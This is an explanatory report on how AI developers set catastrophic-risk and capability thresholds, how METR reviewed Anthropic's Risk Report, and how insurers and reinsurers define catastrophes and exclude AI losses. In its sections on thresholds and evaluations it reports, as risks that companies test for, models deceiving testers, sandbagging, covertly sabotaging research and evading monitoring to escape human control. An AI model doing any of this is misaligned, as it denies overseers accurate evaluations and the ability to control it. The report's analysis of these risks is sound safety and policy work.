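Companies could keep two thresholds but use a different term for each, reserving "catastrophic risk" for the legal definition and choosing another term, with its own figures, for larger disasters. OpenAI could use "severe harm" for the larger disasters if it stopped also using the term for 50 deaths. Anthropic could restore its 2023 examples as a minimum and describe threats to civilization separately. Until companies separate the terms, anyone who claims that a model has a low catastrophic risk needs to specify which definition the company used.

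## How do companies turn a level of harm into a capability threshold?

To set a capability threshold, a company works out what a model would have to be able to do to make a catastrophe much more likely, and then tests for that ability. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons illustrates the five steps:

1. Choose a harm. OpenAI starts from severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
2. Describe how a model could bring it about, in what companies call a threat model. Here, terrorists want to use a known weapon but lack the skill to make it, and a model helps them.
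3. Name the capability that would make this more likely. OpenAI's choice is the ability to give novices meaningful help that the tools of 2021 could not.
4. Choose tests that stand in for the capability. Testers can't ask novices to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems.
5. Judge the results. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice.

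A mistake at any step can make the threshold wrong. For example, if would-be attackers mostly lack equipment rather than knowledge, a model could pass every test of knowledge without adding much danger. Tests can also measure a risk only indirectly. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons too, because biological attacks could do more damage. A model that was unusually good at chemistry might therefore go undetected.

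### How a model changes expected deaths

The expected deaths per year from a type of attack are the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the number of deaths per successful attack. In a hypothetical case, a model helps people make a known chemical weapon. The model triples their chance of success, and ten more groups try each year because the attack now looks easier.

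| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Deaths per success | 300 | 300 |
| Expected deaths per year | 60 | 270 |

The model adds 210 expected deaths a year, although a successful attack is no deadlier than before. A harm threshold sets a level for only one factor in that estimate, the number of deaths per successful attack. The attack is large enough to meet the threshold in the US state laws, which require more than 50 casualties, but too small for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands. This is true with or without the model, so neither threshold measures the risk the model adds.

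Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies work backwards through this calculation to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a company accepts at most 10 extra deaths a year and assumes the number of attempts stays at 20. The model may then raise the chance of success by no more than 10 ÷ (20 × 300), or about 0.17 percentage points. The capability threshold would be the ability to raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to about 1.17%.

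No practical test could detect such a small change, since a trial would need tens of thousands of novices with the model and as many without it. The increase the company could allow also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. If the company assumed two attempts a year instead of 20, it could allow an increase ten times as large.

This helps explain why companies' thresholds use words like "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of percentages. The wording lets a company avoid publishing an assumption about the number of attackers, but the company still needs one to justify where it set the threshold.

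Estimates of loss-of-control risk don't seem to have become much more reliable since Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even for the next few months.

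A capability threshold also doesn't account for safeguards. If safeguards stop 27 of the 30 groups from getting the model's help, those 27 still have a 1% chance of success, and only the other three have a 3% chance. Expected deaths fall from 270 to 108, although the model is just as capable. Crossing a capability threshold is therefore usually a reason to add safeguards rather than a finding that the model is too dangerous to release.

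### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI classifies a model as High if it makes existing kinds of attack significantly easier, and as Critical if it could make possible a new kind of attack "with no ready precedent". It requires safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well. Its 2025 framework also requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

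For biological and chemical weapons, a High model mainly affects how many attacks are attempted and how likely they are to succeed, because the weapons already exist. A Critical model could also raise the number of deaths per successful attack. It could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI warns that such threats could kill millions of people.

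The cybersecurity threshold is less closely tied to deaths. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI is concerned that this could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That is plausible, but OpenAI does not explain how many more attacks it would take to cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

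OpenAI's compliance framework adds a lower tier, so each danger it rates has three. In the lowest tier for cyberattacks, a model gives no more help than public resources do, or assists with attack methods that are already known. The tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model can work alone and avoid detection:

- In tier 1, it deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to do so.
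- In tier 2, it can reliably evade several methods of detection.
- In tier 3, it is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI calls most of these loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Testing for tier 3 is difficult because a model that could evade monitoring might also evade the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has published none because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

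### Weapons thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers nearly the same capability as OpenAI's High level, even though the two companies define catastrophic harm differently.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a hypothetical team of much better-equipped attackers, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design to use, for a weapon whose consequences could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

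This is one of the most complete thresholds any company has published, because it specifies the attacker, the obstacle, the comparison and the size of the harm. The harm is so large that even very unlikely events are worth worrying about. If one team a year tries to make a weapon that would kill 5 million people, and a model raises its chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths rise from 500 to 5,000 a year, even though the chance of success rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

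Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then finds the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

DeepMind's level for CBRN weapons is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A model reaches it if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In the invented chemical weapons case, DeepMind would consider the 210 extra deaths as well as the tripled chance of success. But it would still need to decide whether 210 deaths a year is severe, because the threshold doesn't give a number.

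Other companies' 2025 frameworks used different tests for how much a model's help matters. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could be catastrophic, so a model that made such an attack easier might not meet that test. Microsoft set four levels of risk, partly by the attacker's education. A model that helped only an expert with a known weapon was medium risk, while one that gave meaningful help to someone with a science degree was high risk.

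### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a capability threshold for faster AI research, which doesn't kill anyone directly but could improve models so quickly that every other danger arrives before people are ready. An estimate of expected deaths would be close to guesswork, so the company bases the threshold on the speed of progress instead.

Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative test is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

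Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the combined improvement would be 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

Researchers would have to work faster still, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally. In this model, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress with the same computing power requires nine times as much labor, the square of three. Cotra estimates that the required increase is fourfold to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold after several months, as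 the easier ideas run out. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

The question of whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold arose in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

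Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced in a securities filing that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is going.

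The difference could affect whether Anthropic has to get an outside review. Its policy requires one for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning a model that crosses the automated research threshold. But dramatic acceleration describes a company's progress, not a particular model. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model, and the policy does not clearly settle the point.

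### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. These tests can help rule out a capability but do not establish it, because a model might answer every written question about laboratory work and still be of little use to a novice whose experiment has failed. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behavior, before making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

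OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. That seems the right policy, since adding unnecessary safeguards usually does much less harm than leaving out necessary ones. But an outsider who hears only that a model has reached the High threshold can't tell whether tests found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out.

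Tests can also underestimate a model. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't get around the sandbagging, its framework recommends assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

Anthropic once specified its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it switched to arguing that each model is far enough from a threshold. It said fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious. In the same revision it dropped its fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science could not support a precise figure. The change made outside review more important, because two evaluators can disagree about an argument more easily than about a test score.

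Outside reviewers often depend on the company for their evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

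### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims, partly because they probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to sabotage research without anyone noticing. It acknowledges that the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and might recognize more often that they are being tested.

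Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

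The review was fairly limited, because METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm gets weaker with every new model. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company needs good evidence about its safeguards and the model's aims, and METR found that evidence lacking.

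METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers can't easily check who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its separate assessment of the pace of research, to avoid helping rival developers. The reason is understandable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

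### Can companies move the thresholds?

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can act on it early. In the chemical weapons case, testers might discover within a few weeks how the model affects novices, before any attack succeeds.

The main disadvantage is that the company writes the threshold and can rewrite it as its models get closer. Anthropic, which publishes a log of its changes, has revised its thresholds often:

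| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and replicate independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only further evaluation |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits its threshold for AI research into two levels and adds one for helping state weapons programs |
| February 2026 | It drops the lower research level, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
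| May 2026 | It lowers the severity required for novel weapons from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable |
| July 2026 | It clarifies that automated research does not count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress is constant or slowing |

The May 2026 change made the policy stricter by making the threshold for novel weapons easier to cross. The October 2024 change did loosen a rule, but because Anthropic no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, were dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

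The February 2026 revision is harder to defend. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The revision removed both the threshold and the promise. Anthropic's models were bound to reach this threshold before the higher one, so the public lost the earlier warning. Anthropic now acknowledges that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

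The July 2026 revision also narrowed the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, but automation keeps it at the normal rate. AI has doubled the speed of research, yet Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. This is fair, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, even with the narrower wording.

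One explanation for that announcement is that crossing the threshold had become less burdensome. Under the old policy, it could have required expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it. The new policy mostly requires Anthropic to work towards published safety goals and disclose more. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

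Companies need to correct bad thresholds, and some of the early ones were bad. They could make revisions easier to trust by testing each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any change. If a model crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to explain publicly why that no longer mattered.

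## How do insurance and reinsurance contracts define a catastrophe?

Most insurers define a catastrophe by the total cost of claims and the number of policies affected, rather than the number of deaths. A hailstorm that does $4,000 of damage to each of 10,000 insured cars costs insurers $40 million and can count as a catastrophe even if nobody is hurt. A ferry accident that kills 60 people might not count, because it may produce claims on only a few policies. Deaths usually matter through the claims they lead to, such as lawsuits by families. Life reinsurance is an exception, since its catastrophe contracts often require a minimum number of deaths in one event.

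The number of policies affected matters because an insurer relies on most customers not claiming at once. It can pay for one burned house out of the premiums from thousands of others, but a wildfire that burns 5,000 houses could bankrupt it.

### The $25 million test for a US catastrophe

In the United States, the usual reference is Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates losses for the whole insurance industry. According to Verisk, PCS gives an event a catastrophe serial number if insured property losses exceed $25 million and the event affects a significant number of policyholders and insurers. A PCS executive described a slightly stricter test in Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*, where the event must be likely to affect the majority of the insurance market and to produce a significant number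 of claims. Neither test sets a number for "significant", so PCS has to use its judgment.

A $400 million fire at one factory would normally fail this test, because only one policyholder has a loss. PCS would record it separately as a "large loss".

Verisk's 2022 guide, *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, explains which losses PCS counts. They include business interruption (the income a business loses while it can't operate), so the lost income in the hospital attack could count if the hospitals had insured it, though it probably would not count under California's SB 53. PCS leaves out uninsured damage, and its main estimates also leave out flood losses that the federal flood insurance program covers. A flood could therefore destroy $500 million worth of homes without becoming a PCS catastrophe if few of the owners had private flood insurance.

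The threshold has not kept up with inflation. PCS was already using $25 million in 2005, when Insurance Journal (2005) reported that it was adding a $5 million threshold for terrorism. Adjusted for inflation, that $25 million would be more than $40 million now. The threshold also varies by country. An earthquake that cost insurers $1 billion would qualify in the United States but not in Japan, where the threshold is $2 billion. PCS also uses a simpler method in Japan, which requires less work from insurers than its detailed surveys in the United States.

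PCS has a separate test for cyber catastrophes, with a threshold of $250 million in insured losses worldwide. The losses must share a "common source, cause, scenario, or mechanism" and affect more than one insurer and more than one customer. The hospital attack would probably qualify if insurers covered at least $250 million of its $1.2 billion cost. The test does not depend on whether criminals directed the attack, how many patients died or whether an AI model helped.

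PCS began by helping insurers set aside money for claims, but its figures now also determine some payments. An industry loss warranty pays when losses across the industry exceed a set amount. Suppose an insurer buys one that pays $20 million if a hurricane costs the industry more than $10 billion. If the PCS estimate is $9.9 billion, the insurer gets nothing, however large its own losses are. Some catastrophe bonds, which pass insurers' risks on to investors, work the same way.

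These contracts avoid arguments about the buyer's own claims, but the loss estimate they rely on can take a long time to become final. PCS usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after a US catastrophe, then repeats its survey for the largest ones until the figure stops changing. This took four months for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina.

### How a catastrophe treaty pays

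Most catastrophe reinsurance pays based on the losses of the insurer that bought it, not the industry's losses. A reinsurance contract that covers a whole group of policies is called a treaty. The two main figures in a catastrophe treaty are the retention, which is the part of each event's losses that the insurer bears itself, and the limit, which is the most the reinsurer will pay above the retention.

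Suppose a treaty has a retention of $50 million and a limit of $50 million. For each event, the insurer bears the first $50 million of losses and the treaty pays up to the next $50 million. If a storm costs the insurer $30 million, the treaty pays nothing. If it costs $80 million, the treaty pays $30 million. If it costs $130 million, the treaty pays $50 million and the insurer bears the other $80 million.

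The words "per event" can matter more than either figure. Suppose a faulty software update shuts down 1,000 small businesses, and each makes a valid claim for $100,000. The insurer owes its customers $100 million in total, but what it can recover from its reinsurer depends on how the treaty groups the claims:

| Grouping of the 1,000 claims | Treaty pays |
|---|---|
| One event of $100 million | $50 million |
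| Two events, of $70 million and $30 million | $20 million |
| Two events of $50 million each | Nothing |
| 1,000 events of $100,000 each | Nothing |

An insurer sometimes prefers its losses to count as more events. If a treaty paid at most $50 million per event, an insurer with $200 million in losses would recover $50 million from its reinsurer for one event, but $100 million for two events of $100 million each, provided that the treaty renewed the limit after the first.

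The same question arose over the World Trade Center, in a dispute about ordinary property insurance. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had cover of about $3.5 billion per occurrence, and argued that two planes hitting two towers made two occurrences. The attack counted as one occurrence for most of his insurers, because their policy form grouped losses from a series of similar causes. A jury found two occurrences for nine other insurers, whose wording did not settle the matter. That finding raised the most he could recover to about $4.6 billion.

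### Events, causes and hours

Some aggregation clauses group losses by event and others by cause, which is usually broader. English courts treat an event as something that happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. If a bank trains its staff badly and they sell unsuitable pensions to 1,000 customers over three years, the bad training could be one cause, but each sale would probably be a separate event.

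English judges and arbitrators often use the "unities" test to decide whether losses belong to one event. They consider how closely the losses are connected in time, place, cause and the intentions of the people responsible. For the hospital attack, time, cause and intention all point to one event, but a reinsurer could argue that closures in three countries were more than one event.

Many property treaties also have an hours clause, which limits how long one event can last. Suppose a storm does $15 million of damage a day for five days. Without a time limit, the storm counts as one event of $75 million, and the treaty in the example pays $25 million. With a 72-hour limit, it counts as two events, of $45 million and $30 million, and the treaty pays nothing.

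LPO 98, a common hours clause in the London market, dates from the 1960s, according to CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds seeking recovery of UK COVID-19*. Its standard wording also requires riots and malicious damage to fall within one city, town or village to count as one event.

That limit could decide how much a treaty paid for the hospital attack. Suppose one insurer covered all 30 hospitals, each in a different city, and each lost $40 million. If the attack counted as malicious damage, it would be 30 events, each below the $50 million retention, and the treaty would pay nothing. If it counted as one event of $1.2 billion, the treaty would pay its full $50 million. But many property treaties exclude cyberattacks, so the insurer would need cyber reinsurance, which defines an event differently.

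### Was COVID-19 a catastrophe?

Reinsurance disputes usually go to private arbitration, so courts rarely interpret these clauses. The litigation between the insurer Covéa and its reinsurer UnipolSai was the first in which English courts considered the meaning of "catastrophe", according to HFW's *Reinsurance catastrophes and hours clauses*.

Covéa had insured many children's nurseries against loss of income, including losses not caused by physical damage. In March 2020, the UK government ordered nurseries to close because of COVID-19, and they stayed closed until July. Covéa paid the nurseries and then claimed on its reinsurance treaty, which covered losses above £10 million for each "Loss Occurrence". The claim was worth £69 million (Barnard, 2024, *Reinsurer Loses Appeal Over £69M COVID Catastrophe Claim*).

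The treaty defined a loss occurrence as "all individual losses arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe", but it did not define a catastrophe. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), a summary from the chambers of UnipolSai's barristers, describes the two arguments for refusing to pay:

- A catastrophe has to be sudden and violent and cause property damage, while the pandemic was an ongoing state of affairs.
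- Even if the pandemic was a catastrophe, the hours clause limited the claim to income that the nurseries lost in the first 168 hours.

The arbitrators found for Covéa on both points. UnipolSai appealed to the High Court, which heard the case together with a similar dispute between the insurer Markel and its reinsurer, Gen Re. Fenchurch Law's *Covid “Catastrophe” Triggers BI Reinsurance* explains that the two sets of arbitrators had interpreted similar hours clauses in opposite ways. The High Court ruled for both insurers in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in Covéa's favor that September.

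On the first point, the Court of Appeal found nothing in the dictionary, the contract or market practice that limited catastrophes to sudden events. The contract covered policies that paid for lost income without physical damage, so it would have been odd to require damage for a catastrophe. The judges could overturn the arbitrators only for an error of law, so they decided that the arbitrators were entitled to call the outbreak a catastrophe, not that every pandemic is one.

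The court also held that each nursery's loss occurred when the closure first affected it. If that happened within the 168 hours, all the income the nursery later lost counted too.

Suppose 600 nurseries each lost £1,000 a day for 100 days. On the court's reading, all 100 days count, so the total is £60 million and a treaty with a £10 million retention pays up to £50 million. On UnipolSai's reading, only seven days count, so the total is £4.2 million and the treaty pays nothing. The court noted that UnipolSai's reading would make such cover nearly useless, because a week of lost income would rarely exceed the retention.

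The decision seems right, since a reinsurer that wanted to exclude pandemics or require physical damage could have put that in the contract. But because the treaty didn't define "catastrophe", Covéa had to wait more than four years after the nurseries closed to find out whether it covered the losses. Other insurers can't be sure of getting the same answer, because the result depends on the facts and the wording of each contract.

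### Cyberattacks that impair a country

Insurers have also had to decide when a cyberattack is too much like a war to insure. War exclusions are standard because a war can damage so much property at once that insurers could not pay all the claims.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

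A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and that an attack on a drug company's computers through accounting software did not qualify. The insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

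During the Merck case, insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, began writing clearer exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses in November 2021. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from stand-alone cyber policies that started or renewed from March 31, 2023. At a minimum, they had to exclude attacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security capabilities.

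Under the model clauses, an attack meets this test if it disrupts an essential service, such as hospitals, banks or utilities, and the disruption has a "major detrimental impact" on how the country functions. The clauses don't put a number on this threshold. Harm above it is excluded from cover, whereas a catastrophe treaty starts to pay once losses are large enough.

As a result, whether a company can claim for a cyberattack may depend on how much damage the attack does elsewhere. Suppose a government's hackers break into a small manufacturer and cause $2 million of damage. Its policy can cover the loss if they attack only a few companies, but might pay nothing if the same software also shuts down the country's banks for a week. The rule is hard on the manufacturer but reasonable. Insurers can cover scattered attacks by charging every customer a little, but an attack that disables a whole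 country could produce more claims than they can pay.

The exclusion would not apply to the hospital attack, because criminals carried it out for themselves. If a government had directed it, whether the exclusion applied might depend on the country attacked. Closing ten hospitals would have little effect on a country with 1,500 but could severely affect one with 12.

Some of the model clauses keep cover for computers outside the impaired country. Under those versions, a company in New Jersey could still claim for an attack like NotPetya if it impaired Ukraine but not the United States. Under stricter versions, the company could lose its cover because the attack impaired Ukraine.

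The insurer must also show that a state was behind the attack. Some versions of the clauses let the parties consider a government's public attribution, but others have no rule for attribution. Governments can be slow to blame anyone, and sometimes have diplomatic reasons not to. The United States and Britain took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, a long time for a company to wait for its claim to be settled.

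### Terrorism: an official has to certify the event

When insurers withdraw from a risk, a government can provide a backstop, a promise to pay insured losses above a set level. Standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism before the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Insurers began excluding it afterward, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, and in return the government shares their largest losses.

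Federal money depends on a series of conditions:

- The Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism. It must be a violent or dangerous act that someone commits to coerce the US population or influence the government.
- The act causes more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. Below that, the Secretary can't certify it.
- Insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million across the industry in a calendar year.
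- The insurer's own losses exceed its deductible, which is 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the types of insurance that the Act covers.

The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Suppose an insurer with $500 million in premiums loses $300 million in a certified attack. Its deductible is $100 million, so the government pays $160 million (80% of the other $200 million) and the insurer bears $140 million. If losses across the industry had been $190 million, the government would have paid nothing.

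None of these conditions refers to a number of deaths. The Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds, but Treasury never certified it, and the property and casualty losses appear to have been below $5 million. Motive also matters, so the hospital attackers could not trigger the program if they only wanted money, even if insurers' losses in the United States were well above $200 million.

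Certification gives insurers one answer for all their policies, which avoids the kind of litigation that followed the pandemic. But they then depend on an official who might take months to decide, or might prefer for political reasons not to call an attack terrorism. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that no certified act has ever triggered the program, so nobody knows how well the process works.

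The program will expire on December 31, 2027, unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373–15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway (2026), in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. The bills differed, so at the end of September the chambers still had to agree on one text.

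The House bill would make certification more predictable by requiring Treasury to announce publicly that it was considering an event. Treasury would then have 90 days to decide, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. That change would have little effect on who gets federal money, because the $200 million trigger is much higher.

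### Nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, defines the worst accidents separately from accidents in general. A "nuclear incident" is, roughly, any event in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury or damage. Any such incident, whatever its size, brings the Act's compensation system into effect. Each reactor's operator carries its own insurance, and if that runs out, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a shared pool. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion.

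An "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" has to meet a stricter test, which Congress added in 1966. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find both that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material left the site and that it caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage offsite. The operator then has to give up several legal defenses. For example, victims don't need to prove that the operator was negligent, though they still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries.

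The Commission set numerical thresholds for both parts of the test. One threshold for the release was a whole-body radiation dose of 20 rem to someone off the site. An accident met the damage part if it killed or hospitalized five people off the site within 30 days, or caused $5 million of damage there.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people left the area. It was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power, but in 1980 the Commission found that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because the reactor had released too little radiation. The highest dose anyone off the site could have received was less than 0.1 rem, about 1/200 of the threshold. An accident had to meet both parts of the test, so it could not qualify on economic damage alone.

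Insurers still paid living expenses to families near the plant who had left their homes, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. The finding meant only that people who sued could not rely on the Act to remove the operator's defenses.

The Act is better designed in this respect than a law with only one threshold. People with modest losses can claim without showing that the accident was a catastrophe, and the stricter definition affects only how hard it is for them to win. The Commission's test was also much more specific than the one for terrorism, because anyone with the measurements could check its finding. But the test required high doses of radiation, and most of the harm at Three Mile Island came from evacuation, fear and lost business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes a federal backstop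 for AI in the style of Price-Anderson, which would need a test that measures the kinds of harm people actually suffer.

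## How do insurers draw the line for losses caused by AI?

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their business policies. These exclusions depend on the technology behind a loss, so they can apply to losses of any size. They can apply to a disaster that kills thousands of people, but also to a $3,000 medical bill after a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts. The AI catastrophe insurers worry about most is a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

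### The standard exclusions

The standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary that writes model policy forms. Its three AI forms change general liability insurance, which pays when a business has to compensate other people for certain kinds of harm.

| Form | What it excludes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel |
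| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies that cover a company's products and finished work |

The forms are optional, and none of them mentions a number of deaths or a sum of money. They share one definition of generative AI: a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses" (CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). Verisk based the definition on those used by government bodies and insurance regulators, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

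The definition has no minimum for training compute or capability, so it covers models far too small to count as frontier models. The word "responses" is also vague, since it could include the score from a credit-scoring program, which few people would call generative. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the definition also treats a chatbot that waits for the next question the same as an agent that moves money on its own.

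Insurers' AI exclusions require only a loose link between AI and the harm. CG 35 08, which the Insurance Services Office wrote for product liability, excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. For example, if a crane collapsed mostly because of a worn cable, but the builder had used a chatbot to draft the inspection schedule, the insurer could try to refuse the claim. SB 53, by contrast, requires a material contribution to the harm.

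CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 also don't specify whose AI has to be involved. If CG 40 47 is worded the same way, the insurer of a hospital that had never used AI could still argue after the hospital attack that the patients' injuries arose out of generative AI, because a model had helped the criminals write their software. A court might well reject that argument, but the wording allows it.

### "Absolute" exclusions

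Some insurers write their own, broader exclusions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a similar exclusion for AI in general, including products and services that incorporate it.

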